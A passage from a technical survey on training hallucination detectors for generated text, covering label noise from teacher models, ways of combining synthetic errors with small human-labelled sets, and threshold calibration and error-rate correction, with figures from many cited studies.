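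A single annotator checked 100 of Gemini's labels for RAGognize, and the F1 score was 95.4%. The check covered only whether a response contained an error, not which words were wrong. A test on RAGTruth, which humans labelled, is better evidence of the labels' quality. The detector trained on RAGognize is a small classifier built into Qwen3-4B and trained together with it. Its token-level AUROC was 0.933 on RAGognize's test set, which Gemini also labelled, and 0.903 on RAGTruth, which it had not trained on. A detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.956 on RAGTruth but 0.610 on RAGognize.

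### How many labels are wrong

The share of wrong labels depends on the base rate as well as on the teacher. If the teacher misses a share $m$ of the errors and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the supported claims, the share of wrong labels at base rate $\pi$ is

$$\pi m + (1-\pi)f.$$

Suppose the teacher misses 20% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of supported claims. For 10,000 claims, the result is:

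| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 250 | 475 |
| Wrong labels, overall | 12.5% | 5.75% |
| Wrong among "unsupported" labels | 250 of 4,250 (6%) | 475 of 875 (54%) |
| Wrong among "supported" labels | 1,000 of 5,750 (17%) | 100 of 9,125 (1%) |

At a base rate of 5%, fewer labels are wrong overall than at 50%, but more than half of the outputs labelled as errors are correct. Developers often balance a training set so that each label makes up half of it, as Gekhman and colleagues did. About 28% of the labels in such a set would be wrong at a base rate of 5%, compared with 12% at 50%. Using weak summarizers or withholding passages raises the base rate, which is a good reason to do so, even though the errors then become less typical of a good system.

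FLAN-PaLM's mistakes were mostly missed errors. Ten researchers checked 50 of its "consistent" labels and 50 of its "inconsistent" labels, and found that ten of the "consistent" labels were wrong but only one of the "inconsistent" ones. About two thirds of the full dataset is labelled "consistent", so these rates imply that FLAN-PaLM missed roughly 28% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 1% of the faithful summaries.

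Other labelling models are less accurate. Chen and colleagues had a large commercial model label the answers in TRIVIA+, and only 75% of its labels matched the human ones. Its published scores imply that it missed about 18% of the unfaithful answers and flagged about 29% of the faithful ones.

### Random mistakes and blind spots

Wrong labels do limited damage if they have nothing to do with what a claim is about. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that claim $x$ contains an error. If the teacher's mistakes are random within each class, the probability that it labels the claim "unsupported" is

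$$q(x) = (1-m)\,p(x) + f\,(1-p(x)) = f + (1-m-f)\,p(x).$$

A student with enough data learns $q$ instead of $p$. For the teacher in the table, $q = 0.05 + 0.75p$, so a claim that is certainly an error scores 0.80 and one that is certainly supported scores 0.05. The scores are compressed but keep their order, so AUROC is unchanged and a new threshold corrects for the compression. With less data, the label noise still does some harm because it narrows the difference between errors and supported claims.

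Now suppose the teacher catches every error except those of one kind, which makes up 20% of all errors. In the tram example, it might always accept an invented response to a real request, such as "Keller turned down her chief engineer's request for more time." The share of missed errors is the same as before, but the student now sees all such claims labelled "supported" and learns to accept them. More data labelled by this teacher reinforces the mistake. If the team also tests the student on the teacher's labels, the test counts these misses as correct, so a student that misses a fifth of the errors can appear to miss none.

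*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) has a proof that supports the same conclusion for classification in general. A student that learns a teacher's first-choice label is sure to be right only if the correct label outnumbers each wrong one by a margin within every class. The teacher has to meet the same condition, so copying its first choice doesn't weaken the requirement. In the tram example, the student is trained only on the wrong label for that kind of error.

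Experiments only partly support the claim that systematic label noise does more harm than random noise. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on several versions of the TRIVIA+ labels. Its F1 was 0.663 with clean labels, 0.631 with 15% of them flipped at random, and 0.643 with the commercial model's labels. The paper's introduction describes systematic noise as the harmful kind, but the results show no significant difference. The paper also cites an earlier study of text classification in which BERT was robust to random noise but not to noise from automatic labelling.

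Results from TrueTeacher fit the theory better. Gekhman and colleagues flipped an extra 5.5% of their labels at random, which made the labels about as accurate as Falsesum's. The large student's AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.855, though a much smaller student's fell by 0.028. They also had FLAN-PaLM relabel Falsesum's summaries, which raised the large student's AUROC from 0.808 to 0.853. If FLAN-PaLM was about as accurate on those summaries as on its own data, which nobody measured, Falsesum's wrong labels lowered AUROC about five times as much as random ones. Falsesum's mistakes are systematic, because it labels a summary false even when the model has filled the gap correctly.

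Recent teachers also make mistakes in a consistent direction. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 95.3% of 1,853 short answers. It missed 0.46% of the wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A student trained on such labels could learn to treat cautious wording as a sign of error. These labels concern factuality, but a teacher that judges faithfulness could have the same bias.

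The instructions given to the labelling model can also cause it to mislabel answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from seven language models with human judgements of whether 900 answers were factual. When the prompt asked for faithfulness to a short reference answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that people had judged factual and missed four errors. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, it flagged 76 of those answers and missed 47 errors.

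Many of the 381 flags may be correct if the standard is faithfulness, but Claude Opus 4.7, given the same prompt, flagged only 84 accepted answers. The two strong models applied different definitions, and a detector trained on either model's labels would learn that model's definition along with its mistakes.

Having the teacher check its own labels doesn't solve this. Gekhman and colleagues prompted FLAN-PaLM to confirm each of its "consistent" labels and removed the examples where it didn't. This discarded 15% of the data and made the remaining labels about five percentage points more accurate, but the student's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.864 to 0.860. The filter can't remove a wrong label if the teacher misses the same error again when checking. Rykov and colleagues recommend using several different models as annotators, which helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

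## Training on synthetic errors and a few human-labelled ones

A team that has labelled a few hundred outputs of its own system can combine them with pseudo-data for training. The human labels follow the team's own definition of an error and cover errors the system really made, while pseudo-data are more plentiful but differ from those errors in the ways described so far. How the team combines the two matters a good deal, and the simplest way can work worse than training on the human labels alone.

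### Four recipes

Suppose the team has 500 labelled outputs and 50,000 synthetic examples.

- **Pooling.** The team shuffles everything together and trains once. Human examples make up 1% of the pool, so the detector mostly learns from synthetic ones.
- **Weighting.** The team still trains once, but each human example counts for more than a synthetic one.
- **Staged training.** The detector trains on the synthetic data first and on the human examples afterwards.
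- **Training the generator.** The human-labelled errors teach a language model to write similar ones, and the detector trains on what that model writes.

Pooling is a special case of weighting. With $n_h$ human and $n_s$ synthetic examples, a weighted detector minimizes

$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i \in \text{human}} \ell_i \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j \in \text{synthetic}} \ell_j,$$

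where $\ell$ is the detector's loss on one example and $\alpha$ is the share of the total weight that goes to the human data. Pooling sets $\alpha$ to $n_h/(n_h+n_s)$, here 1%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each human example counts 100 times as much as a synthetic one.

Sampling real and synthetic examples at a fixed ratio has much the same effect. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), which studies object detection in images, draws each training example from the real images with a probability of one half, whatever the sizes of the real and synthetic pools. With the mix fixed, adding more synthetic images kept improving the results. That makes sense, because the extra images no longer reduce how often the model trains on real ones.

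### The best weight in theory

The bound on the loss given earlier covers a detector trained on synthetic data alone. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, proved bounds for training on a weighted combination of two errors. A later version has this form:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{nat}}(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{nat}}(h^*) + K\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{n_h}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_s}} + 2(1-\alpha)A, \qquad A = \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

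Here $\hat h$ is the detector that minimizes the weighted training error, and $h^*$ is the best detector in the family on natural data. The square root reflects sampling noise and is large when most of the weight rests on a few examples. The factor $K$ grows roughly with $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is the complexity (VC dimension) of the family. The last term accounts for the error from learning on the wrong distribution, and $A$ combines the divergence and the labelling conflict from the earlier bound. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks this term, but raising it beyond the pooling weight adds noise.

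Replacing $K$ with $2\sqrt{V}$, which drops constants and logarithms, gives a formula for the best weight. If $n_h$ is at least $V/A^2$, the best $\alpha$ is 1. Otherwise it is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{n_h}{n_h+n_s}\left(1+\frac{n_s}{\sqrt{(V/A^2)(n_h+n_s)-n_h n_s}}\right).$$

Take a simple detector with $V = 1{,}000$, about the complexity of a linear classifier with a thousand weights, and 50,000 synthetic examples. With 2,000 human labels and a gap of $A = 0.5$, $V/A^2$ is 4,000 and the square root is about 10,392. The best weight is then $0.0385 \times (1 + 4.81)$, or 22%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

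| Human labels | No gap ($A = 0$) | $A = 0.25$ | $A = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 3.8% | 11.0% | 22.4% |
| 4,000 | 7.4% | 21.8% | 100% |

Pooling the synthetic and human-labelled examples is best when there is no gap between them. As the gap widens or human labels accumulate, the human data should get more weight than their share of the pool. At 2,000 labels and a gap of 0.5, one human example should count about seven times as much as a synthetic one. At 4,000 labels the synthetic data should get no weight, even if their supply is unlimited, because the noise from using human labels alone, $\sqrt{V/n_h}$, has fallen to 0.5, the same as the gap.

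The formula is no use for setting $\alpha$ in a modern detector. With $V$ at one million, as in the earlier example, the threshold at a gap of 0.5 would be four million labels, but in the experiments below the benefit of synthetic data nearly vanishes at 10,000. The bound describes the final minimum of a weighted loss, so it does not distinguish between mixing the data and training on them in stages. It also assumes that the human-labelled examples are a random sample of the text the detector will check, which is often untrue of labels taken from a public dataset.

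### What 2,000 labels do on their own

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* compares training on human labels alone with training on synthetic errors for XSum. For earlier work, people had marked every unsupported word in 2,500 XSum summaries, written by four systems and by the BBC. Goyal and Durrett trained their three detector designs on 2,000 of these and tested them on the other 500. The same designs had hardly beaten guessing when trained on 40,000 or 50,000 synthetic examples.

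| Design | What it learns from | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | one verdict per summary | 65.6% |
| DAE-Weak | one verdict per summary, spread over word links | 70.9% |
| DAE | a label for every word link, from the marked words | 78.7% |

The first two designs use the same information, so the 5.3-point difference between them comes from the design. The next 7.8 points come from knowing which words are wrong. Finer labels also made the detector better at locating the error, with a word-level F1 of 65.0 for DAE and 59.1 for DAE-Weak.

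A team with a small budget should probably ask annotators to mark the wrong words in a summary as well as accept or reject it. Marking takes extra time, but an annotator who rejects a summary has to find the error anyway.

*RAGTruth* (2024) made the same case at a larger scale. A Llama model fine-tuned on its word-level human labels was competitive with detectors built by prompting GPT-4. Neither study mixed human and synthetic data, so neither shows whether adding synthetic examples would have helped.

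### Replacing human examples with synthetic ones

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced a growing share of the human examples in a training set with synthetic ones, keeping the size of the set fixed. They used eight datasets, four for verifying claims against a text and four for answering questions from a text. For every human example, GPT-3.5 wrote a synthetic one from the same text. Ashok and May then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture and tested it on human-written examples.

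Replacing up to 90% of the human data did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot. The question-answering results show the pattern. The scores are BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches the reference answer:

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
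| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

In a second experiment, training sets usually had 5,000 examples, and 125 human examples were enough to reliably improve on purely synthetic data. BLEU rose in all three runs on each of the four question-answering datasets, by 1.8 to 27.1 points. With only 1,000 training examples in total, the results were less stable, and in a minority of cases the human examples didn't help.

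This is a form of pooling, and it worked better than synthetic data alone with human examples making up only 2.5% of the data. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found that, in language-model fine-tuning, performance declined gradually as the synthetic share rose, with a measurable loss at just 10%. The two findings are compatible because, at a fixed total size, a synthetic example is usually less useful than the human one it replaces, and the first few human examples help the most.

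Several details limit how far this applies to faithfulness detectors. Both halves of the mixture contain deliberate errors rather than natural ones, since annotators for FEVER, one of the verification datasets, made their claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The synthetic half also had more human help than most teams could provide. Each prompt included three examples from the full human training set, and Ashok and May told GPT-3.5 which label to write for, because otherwise 90% of its claims were true.

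### The price of a human label

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones. They trained on synthetic sets of different sizes $x$ and fitted a curve to the resulting performance $y$:

$$y = a_0 + a_1\log x.$$

They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and measured the new performance $y^*$. According to the curve, a purely synthetic set would need $\exp((y^*-a_0)/a_1)$ examples to do as well. The table gives the extra synthetic examples needed, over several starting sizes, and divides by 200 to get the break-even price:

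| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples, median | Extra synthetic examples, mean | Break-even price of a human example, in synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 236 | 1,155 | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 17,333 | 30 to 87 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 17,672 | 85 to 88 |
| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | 281,951 | 185 to 1,410 |

Human annotation is more cost-effective if a human-labelled example costs less than this many synthetic ones. The paper reverses this comparison. For WANLI, it recommends human annotation if a synthetic example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one, which would never happen. The ratio of 73 is also somewhat below the 85 to 88 that the published counts imply.

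At 20 cents for a human label and one cent for a synthetic response, roughly the prices in Zhang and colleagues' chatbot study, 200 human examples would cost $40. Matching them with synthetic data would cost an average of about $177 on WANLI and $12 on FEVER. FEVER is therefore an exception to the claim that 200 human examples are worth at least ten times as many synthetic ones on every dataset, since its median is close to one synthetic example per human example. Accuracy on FEVER levelled off at about 89%, after which more data of either kind helped little.

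The larger estimates are sensitive to error because the formula is exponential. If the curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in $y^*$ can multiply the estimate several times over, which is presumably why the mean for FairytaleQA is almost eight times the median. Ashok and May advise against taking that estimate literally and read it as a sign that human data can sometimes reach a level that synthetic data never would.

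### Synthetic data first, human data last

The best evidence on staged training comes from detecting errors in image descriptions. In *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024) trained detectors to mark the parts of a description that the image does not support. The human labels come from M-HalDetect, a set of descriptions generated by the model InstructBLIP, so the errors are natural.

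The team's synthetic errors resemble the ones Zhou and colleagues made with BART. GPT-4 had written roughly 122,000 responses about images and linked phrases in them to regions of the picture. A program hid those phrases, and a small language model that never saw the picture filled the gaps. For example, "a man holding a red umbrella" might become "a man holding a guitar". The program kept the model from repeating the original phrase and labelled the replacements as errors.

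The team then fine-tuned four models on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 human-labelled descriptions, with and without first training them on the synthetic data. The scores are F1 in percent, averaged over supported and unsupported spans. A predicted span counts only if its overlap with the human-marked span is at least half of the text the two cover together.

| Base model | 500 labels: alone → staged | 1,000 labels: alone → staged | 10,000 labels: alone → staged |
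|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 18.0 → 25.3 | 18.6 → 23.4 | 31.5 → 31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 22.8 → 26.6 | 21.0 → 25.9 | 30.0 → 30.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 23.8 → 26.5 | 24.1 → 27.3 | 30.0 → 30.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 21.8 → 25.2 | 19.4 → 26.2 | 29.6 → 30.4 |

For every model, 500 labels after synthetic training gave a better detector than 1,000 labels without it. Synthetic training raised scores by an average of 4.3 points at 500 labels, 4.9 at 1,000 and only 0.6 at 10,000. This matches the theory, in which synthetic data matter less as labels accumulate. The largest gain at 500 labels, 7.3 points for LLaVA-1.6 13B, probably overstates the benefit. Two of the four models scored lower with 1,000 labels than with 500 when they trained on labels alone, so scores probably vary randomly by a couple of points.

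Whitehead and colleagues also tried pooling with the largest LLaVA-1.6 model:

| Training | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 18.0 | 18.6 | 31.5 |
| Pooled with synthetic data | 11.8 | 13.3 | 19.1 |
| Synthetic data, then human labels | 25.3 | 23.4 | 31.5 |

Pooling the synthetic and human-labelled examples was worse than discarding the synthetic ones. If the pool contained all the synthetic responses, human examples made up 0.4% of it at 500 labels and 7.6% at 10,000, so the detector learned mainly to find the filler model's substitutions. The synthetic examples did no such harm when they were used first, because training then ended on the human labels.

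That is consistent with the benefit Ashok and May saw from pooling. They compared pooled data with synthetic data alone, whereas Whitehead and colleagues compared it with human data alone. Pooled data can easily work better than synthetic data alone but worse than human data alone.

The quality of the synthetic data still matters in staged training. When the program hid random stretches of text instead of phrases linked to the image, the final detector was noticeably worse at every size. With 10,000 labels, it did worse than a detector with no synthetic training at all. Hiding the phrases linked to the image but filling the gaps with random words also made the detector worse, mainly when labels were few.

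### Weighting against staging

A 2024 contest called SHROOM suited mixed training because it gave participants 30,000 unlabelled outputs from models that translated text, paraphrased it or defined words, plus a small set that five annotators had each judged. Participants mostly compared the outputs with a reference text, which differs slightly from checking them against a source.

Borra, Savelli and colleagues (2024), in *MALTO at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, tested weighting and staging on the same data. A language model called SOLAR pseudo-labelled the 30,000 outputs, and GPT-4 rephrased the 500 human-labelled training examples to make 500 more. In the weighted version, a human-labelled example had a weight of 1.01, a rephrased one 0.4 and a pseudo-labelled one 0.1. In the staged version, the detector trained on the pseudo-labels, then the rephrased examples, then the originals. The team started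 from DeBERTa, once in its ordinary form and once after training on NLI data. These are averages over five runs:

| Training | DeBERTa: F1 on errors | DeBERTa: accuracy | DeBERTa with NLI: F1 on errors | DeBERTa with NLI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.621 | 72.5% | 0.714 | 77.5% |
| Weighted | 0.618 | 74.8% | 0.615 | 75.3% |
| Staged | 0.708 | 79.0% | 0.732 | 80.2% |

Only staging was a substantial improvement, though Borra and colleagues describe both staging and weighting that way. Weighting left the F1 of plain DeBERTa unchanged and lowered that of the NLI-trained version by 0.10. The weighted detectors had high precision but missed about half of the errors.

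The weights may explain part of this. A human-labelled example counted ten times as much as a pseudo-labelled one, but there were 60 times as many pseudo-labelled ones. The pseudo-labels had a total weight of 3,000, the rephrased examples 200 and the original human labels 505, so the original human labels made up only 14% of the total. The comparison is therefore between staging and a rather weak form of weighting. A higher weight on the human labels might have closed the gap, although the team searched for good weights before settling on these.

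Staging also helped much less when the detector had already been trained on NLI. It raised F1 by 0.09 for plain DeBERTa but by 0.02 for the NLI version, a gain within the variation between runs. NLI training is itself an earlier stage on related data, and apparently provided much of the same benefit.

The human labels don't always have to come last. In Hallucination Self-Play, described earlier, the detector trains on them first and still improves afterwards. Yang and colleagues attribute this improvement to a generator that keeps changing, because a fixed generator's errors gradually become easy for the detector to catch. With the usual fixed set of synthetic errors, it is safer to train on the human labels last.

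### Teaching the generator

Human-labelled errors can also be used to train the model that generates synthetic ones. Rykov, Shishkina and colleagues (2024), in *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, split SHROOM's labelled validation examples by task and label, then trained a small add-on for Llama 2 7B on each of the six groups. Three add-ons learned to write errors and three to write correct outputs, from 1,017 examples in total. The team then ran them on SHROOM's unlabelled inputs. In one example, "I know you kissed Tom" became "I know you're going to beat someone".

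In theory this makes good use of a small set of labels, because each labelled error can shape thousands of synthetic ones, but the generators were unreliable. Many outputs marked as errors contained none, and some marked as correct contained errors. More than 9,000 of the generated definitions began with "any" or "anything", a pattern that a detector could learn as a shortcut. Filtering with an automatic paraphrase score and a few simple rules removed about two thirds of the 103,000 examples.

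The team fine-tuned E5-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns texts into embeddings, on a selection of the rest. Its accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.80 on the test set for one track of the contest, but fell from 0.78 to 0.77 on the other track. Adding the generated data to a second detector's training didn't help on either track.

On paraphrases, data from the trained generators gave accuracies of 0.81 and 0.75 on the two tracks, compared with 0.76 and 0.72 for data from a prompted GPT-4. But the comparison favours the trained generators, because these seem to be scores on the validation set, which also supplied their training examples. Their data may therefore contain information about the test answers, while GPT-4 saw only a few of those examples in its prompt.

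The team also did not fine-tune E5-Mistral directly on the thousand labelled examples. That comparison would be needed to justify the extra step of using a generator, which produces more data but also adds wrong labels to a clean set.

The method is tempting when labels are scarce. The organizers of a related 2025 contest provided no labelled training data, only a small validation set. To work around this, *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write short answers from retrieved text and then insert errors, guided by a few examples. This produced about 48,000 training examples in four languages without training the generator.

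### How far the gain carries

In most of these experiments, the human-labelled training and test examples come from the same dataset. A detector can therefore score higher by learning things about the dataset that have little to do with errors, such as the usual length of a claim, the base rate or the annotators' habits in borderline cases. Ashok and May list this as a limitation.

Their CoQA results suggest that the effect can be large. Removing the last tenth of the human data reduced exact matches with the reference answer from 36.2% to 13.6%. A looser measure, which checks in only one direction whether one answer contains the other, stayed at 58.2%. The model probably still found many of the right answers but put them in longer phrases, as GPT-3.5 tended to do. Much of what the model learned from the human examples on that dataset may have been how long an answer should be.

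When a team checks a single system under a single set of guidelines, learning those habits is part of the detector's task. It becomes a problem when the system, the documents or the guidelines change.

A detector does not necessarily perform much worse on outputs from a summarizer that was missing from its training data. Goyal and Durrett tested DAE on each of the four XSum summarizers, with and without 200 of that summarizer's labelled outputs in the training set. The other 2,000 training examples came from the remaining sources.

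| Summarizer tested | With its own examples | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 79.6% | 82.3% |
| PTGEN | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| TConvS2S | 76.7% | 74.1% |
| TRANS2S | 84.5% | 85.3% |

Leaving the tested summarizer's own examples out of the detector's training data made no consistent difference. However, all four summarizers were trained on the same XSum data, and if they also summarized the same articles, the detector had already been trained on each test article with another system's summary.

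There is also some indirect evidence from BART, a newer system that was not among those labelled. Goyal and Durrett used DAE to find unsupported words in XSum's training summaries and ignored those words when training BART. Crowdworkers judged BART's summaries of 50 articles and called 46.5% factual, compared with 37.4% after ordinary training.

Changing the documents reduced accuracy far more. On CNN/DailyMail, the best detector trained on human-labelled XSum summaries had a balanced accuracy of 55.9%, whereas DAE had reached 76.7% after training on rule-made errors from CNN/DailyMail articles. Human labels from XSum were thus much less useful than crude synthetic errors from the collection being tested. The errors in the two collections are so different that training on one gives a detector little practice with the other.

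### Labels that age

Human-labelled datasets also grow old as the models that produced their errors disappear. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, collected summaries of 75 passages by ten language models that were recent at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the 750 summaries. Detectors that had done well on older benchmarks did badly:

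| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS, which has GPT-4o check separate claims | 62.3% |
| o1-mini, prompted | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.2% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 55.2% |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9% |
| AlignScore, large version | 52.0% |

Bao and colleagues' results can't show whether training data based on older models are useless for newer ones, because the team chose passages for which five detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. TrueTeacher and GPT-4o were among the five, so their low scores are partly a result of that choice. MiniCheck and AlignScore were not, so their scores are slightly more informative, although summaries that are hard for one detector are probably hard for others too. Some of the passages were also written to trick models, for instance by describing two unrelated people with the same profession. Measuring whether training data become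 less useful as models change would require testing the same detectors on random samples from old and new models under the same guidelines.

The definition of an error changed as well. FaithBench has a category of "benign" hallucinations, statements that are true or reasonable but not supported by the source, and the scores above count them as acceptable. The published rates for the ten models imply that about 30% of the summaries in the acceptable class contain one. A detector that treats every unsupported statement as an error would lose points for flagging these summaries. This isn't the main reason for the low scores, though, because for nine of 13 detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were clear, unwanted errors that the detector had passed.

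Labels can also be incomplete from the start. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports a new annotation of 408 questions and summaries from RAGTruth's test set. The original annotators had marked 86 unsupported spans in them, and the new annotation has 865. A stricter standard or smaller spans could explain some of the tenfold increase. But if the training labels have similar gaps, finishing training on them teaches a detector to overlook errors it might have learned to catch from synthetic data.

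A small human-labelled set isn't necessarily the best training data. In *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3 70B to label a large collection of summaries by ten language models. An 8-billion-parameter detector trained on those labels did better on human-labelled tests than the same model trained on a smaller set of human labels. The two training sets differed in both size and labeller, so the result doesn't show that Llama's individual labels were better. Still, a team with a few hundred old labels on another summarizer's outputs should compare them with fresh pseudo-labels on its own outputs before using the old labels for the final stage of training.

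## Using human labels to choose, calibrate and correct a detector

A team can also use a small set of human labels without training on them. The labels can help it choose among trained detectors, set the score at which a claim is flagged, or correct an estimate of how often the target system makes errors. If the detector is a prompted language model, the team can put the labelled examples in the prompt.

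### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Goyal and Durrett found that synthetic test data are a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. Even detectors trained entirely on synthetic errors therefore usually depend on some human labels. Leemann and colleagues tuned Auto-GDA on four labelled sets of 35, 60, 125 and 143 examples. For each dataset, a program tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one whose detector had the highest AUROC on the labelled set.

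With so few labels, luck partly determines which of the 50 detectors scores highest. If half of 35 examples contain an error, the measured AUROC of a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.06. Comparing detectors on the same examples cancels some of this noise, but the chosen settings still look rather arbitrary. The chosen weight on label correctness ranged from 0.02 to 199 across the four tests. Leemann and colleagues also recommend fixed weights between 20 and 50 for teams that don't have the resources for the search, so the exact values probably matter little.

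The labels were likely more useful for choosing the teacher, because the better teacher differed between datasets. On the long answers of LFQA-Verification, AlignScore had an AUROC of 0.904 and HHEM had 0.648, but on RAGTruth summaries HHEM led by 0.805 to 0.729. Even 35 labels are enough to detect a difference of about 0.25, as on LFQA-Verification.

Training on these small sets instead gave a mean AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.878 for Auto-GDA. The exception was SummEdits, where a detector trained on 60 labels scored 0.890 and Auto-GDA scored 0.883.

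Testing a detector on the same labels used to choose it will overstate its accuracy. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tried 36 settings for a combination of three judges and reported the best setting's score on the same items, which they acknowledge is optimistic. As a check, they also chose the settings on four fifths of the items and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts.

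### Setting the threshold

Suppose a detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate on real claims as on synthetic ones, so that only the base rate changes. A team has three possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 at 50% errors | F1 at 5% errors | Precision at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.36 | 23% |
| Medium | 70% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 42% |
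| High | 50% | 2% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 57% |

A team that tunes F1 on synthetic data that is half errors will choose the low threshold. At that threshold, on 10,000 real claims with 500 errors, the detector flags 1,850 claims, and 1,425 of those are false alarms. The medium threshold cuts the false alarms to 475 but misses 75 more errors.

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the medium threshold is the best of the three, and if it is twenty times as bad, the low threshold is best.

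Tuning for balanced accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because balanced accuracy ignores the base rate. The low threshold has the highest balanced accuracy in the table, 85%, however rare errors are. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) combines six human-labelled collections of summaries into one benchmark. The share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6% across the collections. Each detector gets a separate threshold for each collection, chosen on between 634 and 1,281 labelled summaries, and the benchmark reports balanced accuracy. Such tuning corrects for a detector whose scores are higher on one collection than on another, but it doesn't set a stricter threshold for flagging errors where they are rare.

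Some later tests fix the threshold at 0.5 instead of using labels to set it. In Leemann and colleagues' tests, AlignScore's balanced accuracy at that threshold averaged only 64.6%, although its mean AUROC was 0.837. On LFQA-Verification, its balanced accuracy was 59.4% and its AUROC was 0.904. AlignScore ranked those answers very well, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for them, and a few dozen labels could have revealed that.

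The strongest recent models have the same problem. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, and Perplexity Decider, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and its probability. On RAGTruth, both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, but their mistakes were very different:

| Judge | Missed errors | False-alarm rate | Precision on RAGTruth (35% errors) | Precision at 5% errors |
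|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 92% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 64% | 15% |

The precision figures follow from the published error rates. Both judges return probabilities, so a team could move either threshold, but it would need labels to know how far.

The base rate also depends on the unit of text. According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), 943 of the 2,700 responses in RAGTruth's test set contain an error, but only 4.16% of the tokens are part of one. A threshold that suits whole responses could easily flag far too many tokens.

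If 5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains about ten errors. If the detector's true recall is 70%, an estimate from those ten errors has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A false-alarm rate of 5%, estimated from the other 190 claims, has a standard error of 1.6 points. With so few labels, a team can set a threshold by the false-alarm rate it will tolerate, but will have only a rough idea of how many errors the detector misses.

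### Correcting an estimated error rate

A team may want to estimate how often its system makes errors rather than identify which outputs contain them. The share of outputs that a detector flags is a biased estimate of this rate unless misses and false alarms happen to be equal in number. The error rate in a small labelled sample is an unbiased but imprecise estimate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two estimates.

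*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applied PPI to judges trained on synthetic data. ARES evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. A language model writes questions and answers based on the passages. For the faithfulness judge, half of the negative examples are answers taken from other passages, and the other half are answers the model wrote to contradict the passage. ARES fine-tunes a DeBERTa model on this data and runs it on the target system's outputs.

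A human-labelled set of about 150 examples or more then corrects the result. If $\hat y$ is 1 when the judge flags an output and $y$ is 1 when a person finds an error in it, the PPI estimate from $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled outputs is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat y_j).$$

The first average is the share of unlabelled outputs that the judge flags. The second corrects the first by adding the share of labelled outputs where the judge missed an error and subtracting the share where it raised a false alarm.

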